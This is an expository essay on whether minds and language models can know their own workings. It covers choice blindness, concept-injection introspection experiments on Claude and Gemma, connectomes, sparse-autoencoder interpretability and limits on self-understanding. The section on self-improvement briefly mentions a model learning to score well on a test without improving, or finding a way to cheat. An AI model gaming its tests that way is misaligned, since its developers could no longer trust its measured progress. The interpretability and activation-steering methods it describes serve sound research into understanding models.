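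*Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome* (Johansson, Hall and colleagues, 2005) describes a way to detect when people give false reasons for a choice. An experimenter showed each of 120 participants 15 pairs of photographs of women's faces. For each pair, the participant pointed to the face they found more attractive, and the experimenter then handed them that photograph and asked why they had chosen it. For three of the pairs, the experimenter used a card trick to hand over the rejected photograph instead.

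Participants noticed 46 of 354 swaps (13%) at the time. Including swaps they claimed only afterwards to have noticed, the total was no more than 26%. They missed swaps between very different faces as often as swaps between similar ones. Most participants then explained their "choice", and some gave reasons that could apply only to the wrong photograph, such as a woman's dark hair when they had picked a blonde. Independent raters found these explanations just as detailed, emotional and confident as explanations of real choices.

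Johansson and colleagues called this choice blindness. It shows that people can give a convincing reason for a choice they never made, so we can't trust a reason just because it is convincing, but it doesn't show that people usually invent their reasons. After a swap, the participant is mistaken about which face she chose, and even someone with excellent access to her own thinking might reason sincerely from that mistake. The faces also belonged to strangers, and little depended on the choice. *People confabulate with high confidence* suggests that people are most likely to invent reasons when only weak internal evidence supported the decision, and a slight preference between two strangers may leave little to remember.

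### When people do know how they chose

The best evidence for introspection comes from choices that people make by weighing several considerations. Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025), in *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, had each participant make 100 choices between two homes to rent, or between two films. The options differed on nine attributes, such as a home's size, its kitchen and the traffic nearby. A person who considers all of them might give each home a value

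V = *w*₁*a*₁ + *w*₂*a*₂ + … + *w*₉*a*₉

and choose the home with the higher V. Each *a* is the home's score on one attribute, and each *w* is a weight that says how much the person cares about it. (These are not the weights of a neural network.) The researchers worked out which weights best explained each person's choices, allowing for common shortcuts such as looking at only one attribute. They then compared these with the weights that the person reported.

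The correlation averaged 0.80 and 0.86 in two experiments on homes and 0.57 in one on films. About half the people choosing homes had used a single attribute, which is easy to report, but excluding them lowered the correlations for homes only to 0.75 and 0.82. People found it harder to say which shortcuts they had used. Between 35% and 47% identified the whole method correctly, compared with about 17% expected from guessing.

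Participants also judged their own weights more accurately than outsiders did. Morris and colleagues showed observers all of another person's choices and paid them for accuracy, while the choosers earned nothing extra for accurate reports. The choosers' reports still explained twice as much of the variation in the weights for homes, and five times as much for films. So people can pass the test that Nisbett and Wilson set. Experts had expected less accurate reports. When 147 decision scientists predicted the average correlation for homes, their mean guess was 0.44, and only three guessed as high as 0.80.

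However, in a student thesis on food choices, Farber (2026) found that only 12.9% of 471 participants correctly named the attribute that had mattered most in their choices. Random guessing among the nine attributes would give 11%. But each participant made only 27 choices, which is few for estimating nine weights, so some of the mismatch may come from errors in the estimates rather than in what participants reported.

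The older and newer findings conflict less than they seem to, because they concern different kinds of influence. Morris's participants knew which attributes to consider, and the researchers had told them at the start to pay attention to how they chose. Nisbett and Wilson asked about influences that nobody would think of as a reason, such as an item's position on a table. People seem fairly good at reporting the considerations they weigh and bad at noticing anything else that affects them. They are also poor judges of this ability, since Morris and colleagues found that people who rated themselves as insightful described how they chose no more accurately than others.

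Even an accurate report of this kind describes only the top layer of the mind, as Yudkowsky said of introspection in general. In *Self-Knowledge*, Wilson and Dunn include perception, motor learning and much of personality among the processes people can't consciously access.

### Injecting a concept into a language model

It is hard to know whether to believe a language model's description of its own thinking. The model has learned from a huge amount of text in which people describe their thoughts, so it can write a plausible description whether or not it is true. When researchers at Anthropic traced how one of its Claude models added two-digit numbers, they found that it estimated the rough size of the sum and worked out the last digit separately. When they asked how it had done the sum, the model described carrying the one, as schoolchildren do. Nisbett and Wilson's students similarly gave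 plausible but inaccurate explanations for their choice of detergent.

Researchers have a great advantage with models because they can put known content into the network and see whether the model reports it. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026; first released by Anthropic in 2025) calls this concept injection. It changes the model's activations, the temporary numbers the network computes as it processes a text, but not its weights. The procedure has four steps.

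1. Ask the model to talk about a word, such as "bread", and record the activations in one layer just before it answers. Do the same for many other words and subtract their average. The remaining pattern, *v*, roughly represents what is special about bread.
2. Give the model a new prompt, which explains that researchers may inject a thought into its network and asks whether it detects one and what the thought is about.
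3. While the model processes the question and writes its answer, add the pattern to the activations *h* in that layer. The new activations are *h* + α*v*, where α sets the strength.
4. Compare the answers with those from control trials, in which the researchers add nothing.

A second model graded the answers. To count as a success, an answer had to be coherent, say yes, name the right concept, and claim to detect something before mentioning the concept. Without the last condition, a model could pass by writing "bread" because of the injection, reading its own output and inferring that someone had injected the concept.

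With the best injection layer and strength, Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded in about 20% of trials. It gave no false positives in 100 control trials. In most failures, it simply denied detecting anything. In one trial with the concept "ocean", the model reported that it detected nothing and then added that the ocean was calm. Very strong injections made the output incoherent. Successful answers often included vivid descriptions of what the injected thought felt like, which Lindsey warns the model may have made up.

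An injection might make the model more likely to say yes to any question. To check this, Lindsey injected the same patterns while asking unrelated questions to which the model normally answers no, and found no increase in yeses. The injection might also have made the model more likely to talk about bread, and claiming to detect a thought gave it a chance to do so. Lindsey therefore changed the prompt so that the model could talk about any concept if it detected nothing. The detection rate hardly changed, at 18% of 50 trials.

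The explanation in the prompt made a large difference, though. When Lindsey asked only whether the model was experiencing anything unusual, injections raised the share of yes answers from 20% to 42%, but only 2 of 50 answers suggested that the model recognized the concept. This matters for self-improvement because a system looking for its own faults would not usually have someone to tell it what kind to expect.

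Another of Lindsey's experiments resembles choice blindness. The researchers inserted an out-of-place word, such as "bread", into the model's side of a conversation and asked whether it had meant to say it. The model usually called the word an accident. But if the researchers also injected the pattern for bread into the activations before that word, the model tended to accept the word as intended, and sometimes offered a reason. So the model's answer depends partly on its earlier activations, not only on the text, which is some evidence of privileged access. An experimenter can therefore also create a false record of an intention, much as Johansson did with his card trick.

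Lindsey also found that all the models tested had limited control over their internal patterns. When a model was told to think about aquariums while copying out an unrelated sentence, its pattern for aquariums became stronger in some layers. When it was told not to think about them, the pattern was weaker, but still stronger than usual. The effect lasts only while the model processes the text.

### What the models may be detecting

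Other researchers have since found the effect in models whose weights anyone can download. In *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, Macar and colleagues (2026) injected 500 concepts into Google's Gemma 3, a model with 27 billion weights. They compared the version trained only to predict text with the version that had also gone through post-training, which turns a model into an assistant.

| Model | Detects an injection | Detects and names it | False alarms |
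|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | – | about 20% | 0% |
| Gemma 3 before post-training | about 40% | – | 42% |
| Gemma 3 after post-training | 10.8% | 4.6% | 0% |
| The same, with refusal removed | 63.8% | 24.1% | 7.3% |

Before post-training, Gemma answered yes about as often without an injection as with one, so its answers did not indicate whether there had been one. In another model, OLMo, the ability to detect injections first appeared when the developers trained it on pairs of better and worse answers. The last row shows that detection rose roughly sixfold, with some false alarms, after Macar and colleagues removed a direction in Gemma's activations that makes it refuse requests. Post-training thus seems to teach the model both to detect injections and to deny having any thoughts.

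Macar and colleagues also traced part of the mechanism. Some features in the layers just after the injection respond to many kinds of disturbance and suppress later features that otherwise lead the model to answer no. Naming the concept depends on largely separate parts of the network. Opposite patterns could both trigger detection, so the mechanism does more than push the model towards answering yes. But a system like this is closer to a general detector of disturbances than to a view of the model's own thoughts.

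Other evidence also suggests a general alarm. *Latent Introspection* (2026) found signs of detection in an open model, Qwen-32B, even when the researchers injected a concept only during the first part of a conversation. To find weaker signs, the researchers examined the probabilities behind the model's answers as well as the answers themselves. Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, argue that models can detect that something odd has happened without being able to identify the injected concept.

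In *Can LLMs Introspect?*, Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) tested whether models can distinguish a concept injected into their activations from one suggested by the prompt. Four open models often reported prompted concepts as injections, even when instructed to distinguish the two. A model that reports an injected thought may therefore be detecting little more than that something is unusual. The researchers could not repeat the test on the Claude models because outsiders cannot alter those models' activations. A more capable model might do better.

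Singh and colleagues also re-examined another kind of experiment, in which a model sees sentences labelled according to its own activations and has to predict the labels of new sentences. Models can do this well above chance, but a simple classifier that saw only the input did equally well or better, so their accuracy need not come from knowledge of their own activations. When the researchers used labels unrelated to the meaning of the sentences, the model's accuracy fell almost to what it would get by always giving the most common label. The models' success fails the test, as the women's reports about the job applicant did, because an outsider could match it.

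Concept injection does better here because the input gives no clue about whether an injection has taken place. But Singh and colleagues think introspection in the strong sense requires more than privileged access, because the model must also represent its own states as its own. A rule that prints "my activations were altered" whenever some number exceeds a limit would detect many injections without representing any states this way, and they argue that no measure of accuracy alone can rule this out.

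That extra requirement matters much more for whether models are self-aware than for whether they can improve themselves. A fuel gauge is useful to a driver even though it has no concept of fuel. The practical problem is that the models' reports are unreliable and vague. A report that appears in one trial out of five, in response to a disturbance that researchers created, does not identify which part of a network to change.

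### Predicting and explaining their own choices

Concept injection is artificial, so other researchers have asked models about their ordinary behaviour. *Worth the Weight*, a preprint that gave language models and 436 people a choice task much like Morris's, concludes that recent models know their own decision weights accurately. But accuracy alone would not have satisfied Nisbett and Wilson, because a model that weighs things the way most people do can give the right answer from general knowledge.

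Plunkett, Morris and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Interpretability*, avoided this problem by training models to make choices according to randomly generated preference weights, which nobody could guess. When asked what weights they were using, the models reported them accurately. Singh and colleagues think the study's controls are strong, but both they and Plunkett's team note that training may have given the model a stored fact about itself, which it recalls when asked, much as a person can know her blood type without examining her blood.

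In *Looking Inward* (2024), Felix Binder and colleagues made the most direct comparison between a model's predictions of its own behaviour and an outsider's. They trained one model, A, to predict what it would do in hypothetical situations, such as whether it would favour a short-term or a long-term option. They trained another model, B, to predict A's behaviour from the same records of that behaviour. A's predictions were more accurate than B's. When the researchers then changed A's behaviour with further training, A's predictions changed to match. These results held only on fairly simple tasks.

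A may do this by simulating itself. If someone asks what the second letter of its answer to a question would be, A can work out the answer and then report the second letter. That would be privileged access, because B cannot run A's network, but it wouldn't tell A why it gives that answer. It would also add little for an engineer with a copy of A, who can run the copy and see what it does.

Global workspace theory, a theory of human consciousness that the psychologist Bernard Baars proposed in the 1980s, would explain why the results of thinking are easier to report than the process. In this theory, many specialized processes run in parallel, and a few of their results enter a shared workspace, where all the other processes can use them, including those that produce speech. In July 2026, Gurnee and colleagues took up the idea of a global workspace for language models. If a model does have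 one, its reports about the contents could be accurate, and researchers could check them by reading the workspace from outside. But the workspace would contain things like concepts and intermediate answers, not the weights that produced them, so even a perfect report of its contents would tell developers little about how to improve the model.

### Whether self-improvement needs introspection

Zhang, Yuan and Zhang (2026), in *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models*, argue that it may. Models revising their own work tend to stop improving after a few rounds, and they think the cause may be a threshold like the one that the mathematician John von Neumann described for machines that build other machines. A machine below a certain complexity can build only simpler machines, while one above it can build machines at least as complex as itself. Von Neumann's self-reproducing machine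 has two parts, the working machine and a tape that contains a description of it.

At first sight, a program that contains its own full description looks impossible, because the description would have to contain a description of itself, and so on forever. Programmers avoid this with a trick. The program stores a text and uses it twice, once as instructions to follow and once as data to copy. A program that prints its own code in this way is called a quine. A theorem that the logician Stephen Kleene proved in 1938 makes the idea general. For any computable procedure *g* that takes a program and an input, there is a program *e* such that, for every input *x*,

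*e*(*x*) = *g*(*e*, *x*).

Whatever a computer can do with a program's code, some program can do with its own code. Zhang and colleagues use this theorem to construct a program that runs a simulated copy of itself, evaluates the result and modifies itself accordingly. They call this introspection. They suggest that a system without it can improve itself only partly, or only with outside help, or will eventually get worse. They review the experiments on current models and find evidence only of "quasi-introspection".

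The theorem shows that such a program can exist, but not that anything needs one to improve. Zhang and colleagues call introspection only a candidate necessary condition for *complete* autonomous self-improvement, and they present the claim that current models fall below the threshold as a judgement about the models' architecture. Much of the argument depends on the word "complete". A system that has to be able to rewrite every part of itself plausibly needs a description of every part, but a system that only has to improve doesn't, since it could leave most of its parts alone.

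Outside testing may be enough to improve a system that provides no information about itself. An engineer can change the system and keep the changes that raise its score. Sotala suggested that a mind could test altered copies of itself in the same way. Koch's category of blind modification covers this approach, and evolution produced the human brain without any understanding of brains.

Self-knowledge could still make the search much shorter. If a fraction *p* of the changes an engineer tries are improvements, she needs 1/*p* tests on average to find one. If one random change in a thousand helps and each test takes an hour, she will need about a thousand hours per improvement. If a good account of the system's weaknesses raised the fraction to one in fifty, she would need about fifty. But the blind search would also succeed, and running many tests in parallel would make it faster, so on this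 view introspection affects only how fast a system improves.

Much of the evidence that Zhang and colleagues cite supports the reply. They report that models asked to correct their own reasoning without outside feedback often fail and sometimes do worse, while the systems that keep improving for longer rely on external benchmarks. This suggests that the failing models lack a reliable test, which a fuller self-description would not supply. Zhang and colleagues also say that model collapse, in which models trained on the output of earlier models gradually lose variety, would affect even a system with a perfect model of itself.

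Their own mathematics supports this conclusion. They prove that no general procedure can decide whether a change to a program is an improvement, so even a program with perfect access to its code would have to try many changes and test the results. Running a simulated copy of oneself and evaluating the result is very close to what the engineer does with her copy. The main difference is that the system runs the test itself. If that counts as introspection, self-improvement may well need it, but a system can do it without being able to report on its own thinking. It needs only a copy of its own file, a computer to run it on and a good test.

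The main weakness of the reply is that it depends on a good test. It is easy to check whether a program runs or a proof is valid, but much harder to check whether a model has become better at choosing research problems, since the results may take years to appear. A model can also learn to score well on a test without getting better at what it is meant to measure. In such cases, an honest report that the model was guessing, or had found a way to cheat, would be very valuable. But someone would first have to show that such reports were reliable, which at present means comparing them with outside tests.

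Outside testing works on people too. Nisbett and Wilson describe experiments in which the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley counted who helped someone in distress, and found that people are less likely to help when other witnesses are present. The participants always denied that the others had influenced them, however the researchers put the question. Someone who reads about this effect can resolve to act differently, but she has to remember to do so when someone needs help. An engineer who finds a comparable fault in a model can retrain the model, test it again and replace every copy with the corrected version.

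## Reading a brain and a network from outside

An engineer looking for the cause of a fault can try to read the brain or the network from outside, rather than relying only on what a person or a model can report about their own thinking.

The most detailed map of a brain is a connectome, which researchers can so far make only by cutting the brain up. A language model's developers can read all its weights at any time.

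### Mapping a brain slice by slice

Synapses are too small to see with a light microscope. An electron microscope can show them, but it covers only a tiny area at a time. Researchers therefore cut the brain into thousands of very thin slices, photograph each one, and follow every nerve fibre from picture to picture.

The biologist Sydney Brenner chose a worm for the first attempt. *Caenorhabditis elegans* is a millimetre long, and the hermaphrodite, the more common of its two sexes, has exactly 302 neurons. *The beginning of connectomics* (Emmons, 2015) recounts that Brenner's group in Cambridge planned to trace the neurons by computer, but their room-sized machine had 64 kilobytes of memory and never worked well enough. John White and the technician Eileen Southgate traced them by hand instead, writing coloured numbers on large prints. This took 15 years, and the group published the map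 in 1986.

A fruit fly's brain has about 460 times as many neurons. Zheng, Lauritzen and colleagues (2018) photographed one for *A Complete Electron Microscopy Volume of the Brain of Adult Drosophila melanogaster*. They soaked the brain in heavy metals, which make the cell membranes stand out, and set it in resin. They then cut it with a diamond knife into 7,062 slices, each about 40 nanometres thick, roughly a two-thousandth of the width of a human hair. Their microscopes took about 21 million pictures, and software joined these into one three-dimensional image.

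Six years later, Dorkenwald, Matsliah and colleagues published the map made from these pictures in *Neuronal wiring diagram of an adult brain* (2024). A neural network had found the boundaries between cells and assembled the pieces of each neuron. It sometimes merged two neurons into one or left a branch cut off from its cell, so people had to correct its work. Hundreds of scientists and proofreaders from more than 50 laboratories made the corrections, with help from volunteers from an online game about tracing neurons. The work took about 33 person-years.

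The finished map contains 139,255 neurons. A separate program detected about 130 million synapses in the pictures, but only 54.5 million of them connect two neurons on the map. Most of the receiving ends sit on very thin twigs, and only 44.7% of receiving ends have been matched to an identified neuron. People would have to check over 700,000 more fragments to raise that share to 50%. The gaps matter less for strong connections, which consist of many synapses, and Dorkenwald and colleagues think they have found nearly all of those with ten or more.

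Mammal brains are harder to read. In 1979 Francis Crick gave the exact wiring of a cubic millimetre of brain, together with the firing of all its neurons, as an example of something impossible to ask for. *Functional connectomics spanning multiple areas of mouse visual cortex* (Bae, Baptiste and colleagues, 2025) presents a first draft of both, from the MICrONS project.

The team recorded the activity of about 76,000 neurons in a piece of a living mouse's visual cortex while the mouse watched film clips. They then killed the mouse and cut that piece into 27,972 slices. People watched the cutting machine in shifts around the clock for 12 days, ready to stop it if it seemed likely to lose several slices in a row. Five electron microscopes took about six months to photograph the slices. Software then found more than 200,000 cells and 524 million synapses. After checking a sample by hand, people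 estimated that 96% of the synapses the software marked were real and that it found 89% of all the synapses present.

The software often loses track of axons, which are long and thin. By September 2024, people and programs had made more than a million corrections, but only 1,433 neurons had proofread axons, and some of those were still incomplete. An axon needs between 100 and 1,000 corrections, and a full-time proofreader makes 400 to 600 a week, so one neuron can take from a day to more than two weeks.

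| | Worm (1986) | Fly brain (2024) | Cubic millimetre of mouse cortex (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cells | 302 neurons | 139,255 neurons | over 200,000 cells of all kinds |
| Chemical synapses | about 5,000 | 54.5 million between mapped neurons | 524 million detected |
| Tracing | by hand | by machine, with human correction | by machine, with human correction |
| Work | 15 years | 33 person-years of correction | over a million corrections, unfinished |

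In *Connectomes*, a review of the field, Kyllmann and Keesey (2026) estimate that a human brain has up to 850,000 times as many neurons as a fly's. If each neuron took as much labour as in the fly project, correcting a human map would take about 28 million person-years. Better software should reduce this greatly, and one automated tool has already made more than 164,000 of the corrections to the mouse map. Progress in AI therefore makes brains easier to read too, although they must still be cut up to be mapped.

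### What a wiring diagram leaves out

The method destroys the brain, so the map records a single moment. Nobody can go back to the same fly a week later to see what it has learned, change one of its connections to see what happens, or use the map to improve the brain it came from.

The map is also incomplete as a record of that moment. It shows where one neuron touches another, but not how strongly the first affects the second. Researchers who simulate the fly's brain usually assume that strength is proportional to the number of synapses, but Dorkenwald and colleagues note that an inhibitory synapse can have ten times the electrical effect of an excitatory one. Whether a connection excites or inhibits depends on chemistry, which researchers have to estimate from the pictures with a program. The fly map also omits electrical synapses, where current passes directly from cell to cell, because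 the pictures aren't sharp enough to show them.

A wiring diagram can still reveal new types of neuron and help researchers predict what they do. Earlier researchers had divided Dm3, a kind of neuron in the fly's visual system, into two types. The fly's wiring diagram, or connectome, revealed a third and showed that the fibres of each type run along a different axis of the eye's hexagonal grid. From the connections alone, researchers predicted that these neurons help the fly see shapes and edges. Kyllmann and Keesey report that recordings from living flies later confirmed the prediction.

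Fly brains are so alike that a map of one is a good guide to another, so the researchers could slice one fly's brain and test their prediction on other flies. Bae and colleagues explain that this works less well in mammals, where a single cell type includes a huge number of neurons that respond to different things. They recorded from the mouse before slicing its brain because no other mouse could have shown them what each of its neurons responded to.

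### Forty years with the worm's map

Researchers have had the most time to learn from the worm. Its map had gaps too, and *Structural Properties of the Caenorhabditis elegans Neuronal Network*, published in 2011, describes a major one in the ventral cord, the main nerve along the belly. But the map was good enough to predict what some neurons do. Certain neurons just under the skin looked like touch sensors, and when Martin Chalfie and John Sulston killed them with a laser, the worm no longer responded to a gentle stroke from an eyebrow hair. The wiring also explained why a worm moves away from a touch. Sensors in the tail connect to the circuit for crawling forwards, and sensors in the head connect to the circuit for crawling backwards.

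Other behaviours were much harder to explain. A 2019 review, *Novel Technological Advances in Functional Connectomics in C. elegans*, concludes that researchers cannot predict from the wiring how the whole nervous system produces behaviour.

In *Neural signal propagation atlas of Caenorhabditis elegans*, Randi, Sharma and colleagues (2023) directly tested how well a worm's wiring predicts the signals that pass between its neurons. They used worms genetically modified so that light could activate a chosen neuron and neurons glowed when active. They stimulated neurons one at a time in 113 worms and observed 23,433 pairs of neurons, about two thirds of all possible pairs in the head. They then simulated the same experiment on the wiring diagram, using synapse counts to set the strength of each connection and gene activity to decide which connections inhibit.

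Pairs with large predicted responses tended to show larger real ones. But across all pairs, the predictions were less accurate than guessing the average response for every pair. *R*², which measures the agreement between prediction and measurement, was below zero, whereas a perfect prediction would score 1.

Missing strengths explain only part of this failure. When Randi and colleagues kept the wiring fixed and chose the strengths and signs that best fitted their measurements, agreement improved but was still poor. Neurons can also release molecules that drift to cells they have no synapse with, and a map of synapses doesn't show this signalling. The wiring predicted responses somewhat better in mutant worms that lack much of it. Some of the disagreement may come from the experiment, since the worms were held still and were less active than normal worms, and a neuron's response often varied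 between trials. The simulation also relied on common but simplified assumptions about how neurons behave.

Simulations can do better on part of the network. *A data-driven biology-based network model reproduces C. elegans premotor neural dynamics* (2025) models a core group of neurons that control forward and backward crawling. Left alone, the simulated neurons settled into a state that favours forward movement, a bias that other researchers had also found in the worm's network. Whole-network models remain incomplete, and *Synchronization properties in C. elegans*, a simulation published in September 2026, leaves out signals that travel outside the synapses.

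### Every weight, but no labels

A language model has none of these gaps. Its weights include the exact strength and sign of every connection, and no chemistry operates outside them. Anyone who has the file can record all the activations as the model reads a sentence, change one number, and run the same sentence again. Reading the file doesn't damage it. (For many leading models, only the developer has the file, but the obstacle there is ownership.)

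People had complete information about language models from the start, but it wasn't enough to understand them. In 2017, Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording demonstrated the same problem with a much simpler machine. In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, they used neuroscientists' methods to study an old chip with a few thousand transistors and a fully known wiring diagram. When they disabled transistors one at a time in a simulation, they found some that were necessary for the video game Donkey Kong but not for two other games. These transistors performed simple operations that had nothing to do with any particular game, but a neuroscientist might have concluded from this result that they were specific to Donkey Kong.

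Engineers do understand that chip, because other engineers designed it in separate parts and wrote down what each part was for. In *How Does Brain Code Differ?*, the economist Hanson argues that brains lack this advantage. A programmer with plenty of computer memory can start from scratch and keep the parts of a program separate. Evolution never separated hardware from software, so it had to fit new abilities into a limited amount of tissue, which made brains efficient but tangled. Hanson thinks this makes them hard to understand and modify.

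He was comparing brains with programs that people write. A language model's weights are more like the brain as he described it. The optimizer, like evolution, has a limited number of units to work with, and neither process favors keeping the parts separate or labeling them. The contrast between readable software and unreadable brains is therefore weakest for software like language models, which now does most of the thinking.

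### Finding features

A single unit in a language model often responds to several unrelated things, so researchers can't interpret the model one unit at a time. Many think the model represents a concept as a *direction*, a pattern of activity across many units. In three dimensions, only three directions can be at right angles to each other, but in thousands of dimensions, the number of directions that can be almost at right angles is far larger than the number of dimensions. According to the superposition hypothesis, this lets a network represent far more concepts than it has units, with only a little interference between them.

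Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, looked for such directions in Claude 3 Sonnet, which was then one of Anthropic's commercial models. They used a *sparse autoencoder*, a second network that learns to rebuild the first one's activations from a small number of parts. If **x** is the list of activations in one layer at one token, the autoencoder approximates it as

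**x̂** = **b** + *f*₁**d**₁ + *f*₂**d**₂ + … + *f*ₙ**d**ₙ.

Each **d** is a fixed direction, called a feature, and each *f* measures how active that feature is at this token, with zero meaning that it is absent. The list **b** is a constant starting point. Training adjusts the autoencoder to make the following as small as possible:

‖**x** − **x̂**‖² + λ(*f*₁ + *f*₂ + … + *f*ₙ).

The first term penalizes errors in the copy. The second, weighted by λ, penalizes activity, so the autoencoder learns to use few features at a time. This version assumes that every direction has length 1.

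The largest autoencoder had about 34 million features, but 65% never became active in a test on ten million tokens. Fewer than 300 were active at a typical token. One feature responded to mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages and to pictures of it, although the researchers had trained the autoencoder only on text. Others responded to sarcasm or to errors in computer code. When the researchers increased the activation of the bridge feature, the model began to produce text as if it were the bridge, which is good evidence that the feature affects what the model does.

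The features accounted for at least 65% of the variation in the activations of one middle layer. This figure doesn't measure how much of the model's behaviour the researchers understood. Templeton and colleagues say that their set of features is incomplete and that they have no rigorous way to check whether the features faithfully capture the model's computations. They also warn that a feature for lying shows only that the model represents lying, not that it lies.

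In the same year, researchers at OpenAI measured the effect on a model's behaviour more directly. When they replaced some of GPT-4's activations with an autoencoder's copy, the model predicted text only about as well as one trained with a tenth of the computing power. The copy's errors were small, but it evidently left out a lot of what the model knew.

Millions of features are too many for people to label, so researchers have used other models to do it. In 2023, OpenAI had GPT-4 write an explanation for each of the roughly 300,000 neurons in GPT-2, a much smaller model, and scored each explanation by how well it predicted the neuron's activity. Only a little over 1,000 explanations scored at least 0.8 out of a possible 1. Templeton and colleagues had Claude 3 Opus grade, from 0 to 3, how well a feature's description matched the text that activated it. Using models this way can remove much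 of the labour, as tracing software did for the fly, but even a label that matches the text perfectly may not show what the network uses the feature for.

### Tracing one answer

To explain an answer, researchers also need to know how features affect one another. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku completes a sentence about the capital of the state containing Dallas. The answer is Austin, and the model might have reached it in two steps, from Dallas to Texas and then to Austin, or just learned that Dallas and Austin often appear together.

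The researchers first trained a more readable stand-in, made of features, to give the same outputs as parts of the network. For this one sentence, they then calculated how much each active feature contributed to later features and to the answer. They dropped the small contributions and drew the rest as a diagram. In it, features for Dallas activated features for Texas, which combined with features for "capital" to produce "Austin". A weaker path led straight from Dallas to Austin, so the model used both paths.

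The researchers then tested the diagram on the real model. When they replaced the activity for Texas with activity for California, the model answered "Sacramento". Nobody can do this to the fly whose brain was mapped. Being able to change a model and repeat the same run is a larger advantage than having a complete file of it, because researchers can quickly find out when their explanation is wrong.

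Lindsey and colleagues said the method gave them a satisfying account of only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that even a short prompt could take a person hours to analyse. The method also doesn't explain why the model attends to particular earlier words, which may be the most interesting part of an answer. More recent work has traced other abilities. In 2026, Macar and colleagues studied how Gemma detects injected concepts, but their account also covers only part of the mechanism.

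An explanation of one answer may be of little use to an engineer who wants to improve a model. She would need to know why the model fails at a whole class of problems and which change would fix that without breaking anything else. A trace of the Dallas sentence shows how the model retrieved one fact it had already learned. That gives little guidance on how to design a better reasoner, so developers still rely mostly on training and testing.

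### Is full self-understanding impossible?

Better tools might remove these limits, but the economist Friedrich Hayek thought that a brain's ability to explain brains was limited in principle. In *The Sensory Order* (1952), his book on psychology, he argued that anything that classifies objects must be more complex than the objects it classifies. He regarded explanation as a kind of classification, and concluded that no brain could fully explain a brain as complex as itself.

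Suppose an object can have or lack each of ten properties. There are then 2¹⁰, or 1,024, possible kinds of object. A device that tells them all apart needs at least 1,024 states, one for each kind, and some further parts to do the sorting. To classify itself in this way, a device would need more states than it has.

Hayek thought brain science could make progress despite this. He distinguished a full explanation, which would account for everything a particular brain does, from an explanation of the principle, which describes how brains of that kind work. An explanation of the principle may be enough to improve a brain or a program. A mechanic can fit a better fuel pump without predicting the movement of every drop of fuel.

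The counting argument also assumes that the device must hold every distinction at once. When a system contains repetition, a description of it can be far shorter than a list of its states. Each of a fly's eyes has about 800 columns of similar circuitry, so describing one column covers much of the wiring. Researchers have sorted the fly's 139,255 neurons into about 8,400 types. No one knows whether the human cortex or a large language model can be compressed this well, and some of what they have learned may be a huge number of unrelated facts.

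Kleene's recursion theorem shows that a program can contain a complete description of itself. This disproves a simpler version of the barrier, that no system can contain such a description. An ordinary program can even more simply read its own file from disk.

But Hayek's argument is about understanding a description, and the theorem only covers having one. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no general method can tell from a program's code whether the program will ever stop. A program with a perfect copy of its own code may have no better way to learn what it will do than to run the copy and wait. This limit applies to people as well as machines, but it doesn't prevent either from understanding a particular program.

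People also study the brain in groups. No member of the fly project could have held the whole map in her head, and none needed to, because the map is in a shared database and each person works on part of it. A research community with its libraries and computers is more complex than one brain, so Hayek's premise doesn't rule out the community explaining one. His limit would still apply to the community as a whole, but a community can improve its members' brains or its computers without fully explaining itself.

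A language model without tools faces Hayek's problem. GPT-3 has 175 billion weights. For each token, it passes 12,288 numbers through each of its 96 layers, which makes about 1.2 million temporary numbers. Its longest input is 2,048 tokens, so it can hold about 2.4 billion temporary numbers at once, roughly one for every seventy weights. Even if it used them for nothing else, they could not hold a full copy of its weights. Newer models accept much longer inputs, but they would be no more able than people to understand a network from a list of billions of unlabelled numbers. A model that studies its own weights has to work through them in parts, with tools and stored notes, as human researchers do. Its advantages over a brain are that it can study a copy of itself and that the study does not destroy the copy.

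## Attempts to raise human intelligence by changing the brain

An engineer can test a change on a copy of a model and delete the copy if the change does harm, but nobody can do that with a brain. For decades, people have tried to make healthy brains work better with mental exercises, drugs, electric currents, implants and schooling.

Researchers usually measure the results with intelligence tests. The IQ scale has an average of 100 and a standard deviation of 15, so about two thirds of people score between 85 and 115. An effect size of 0.2 is a fifth of a standard deviation, or 3 IQ points. A higher score doesn't always mean better thinking, because people can get better at a particular kind of test. Psychologists therefore also ask how far a gain *transfers*, or extends to tasks the person hasn't practised.

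### Why a brain is hard to rewrite

An ordinary computer keeps its programs and data in memory, and a separate processor works on them. An engineer can replace a program without touching the data. In a brain, the strengths of the synapses both store what a person has learned and determine how she processes what she sees next.

Each synapse also serves many memories. The physicist John Hopfield showed how this can work in a simple model in 1982. Every neuron is either on (+1) or off (−1), and a memory is a pattern across all the neurons. To store *n* memories, set the strength of the connection between two neurons to

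*w* = *a*₁*b*₁ + *a*₂*b*₂ + … + *a*ₙ*b*ₙ,

where *a*₁ and *b*₁ are the states of the two neurons in the first memory, and so on. If the neurons match in two memories and differ in a third, the strength is 1 + 1 − 1 = 1. Nobody can tell from that 1 which memories produced it. Deleting the third memory would mean changing the connection between every pair of neurons, and a network of just 100 neurons has 4,950 pairs. Real brains are less uniform than this, and some cells matter more than others to a given memory.

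In 1953, a surgeon removed most of the hippocampus from both sides of Henry Molaison's brain to treat his epilepsy. His seizures became rarer, but he formed almost no new memories of events in the 55 years he had left. Changing a language model's weights to improve one ability can likewise damage another, but its developers can go back to a saved copy.

Adult brains also resist large changes. David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel found that keeping one of a kitten's eyes closed during its first few months made the visual cortex largely stop responding to that eye. The same treatment had little effect on an adult cat. After this *critical period*, inhibitory signals and a mesh of molecules around some neurons help hold the wiring in place. When Tommaso Pizzorusso and colleagues dissolved the mesh in adult rats in 2002, the visual cortex became changeable again. But in a later experiment on mice,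 dissolving the mesh in a region involved in fear made it possible to erase fear memories that would normally have been permanent. The mesh thus seems to protect old learning, and removing it throughout a brain might put that learning at risk.

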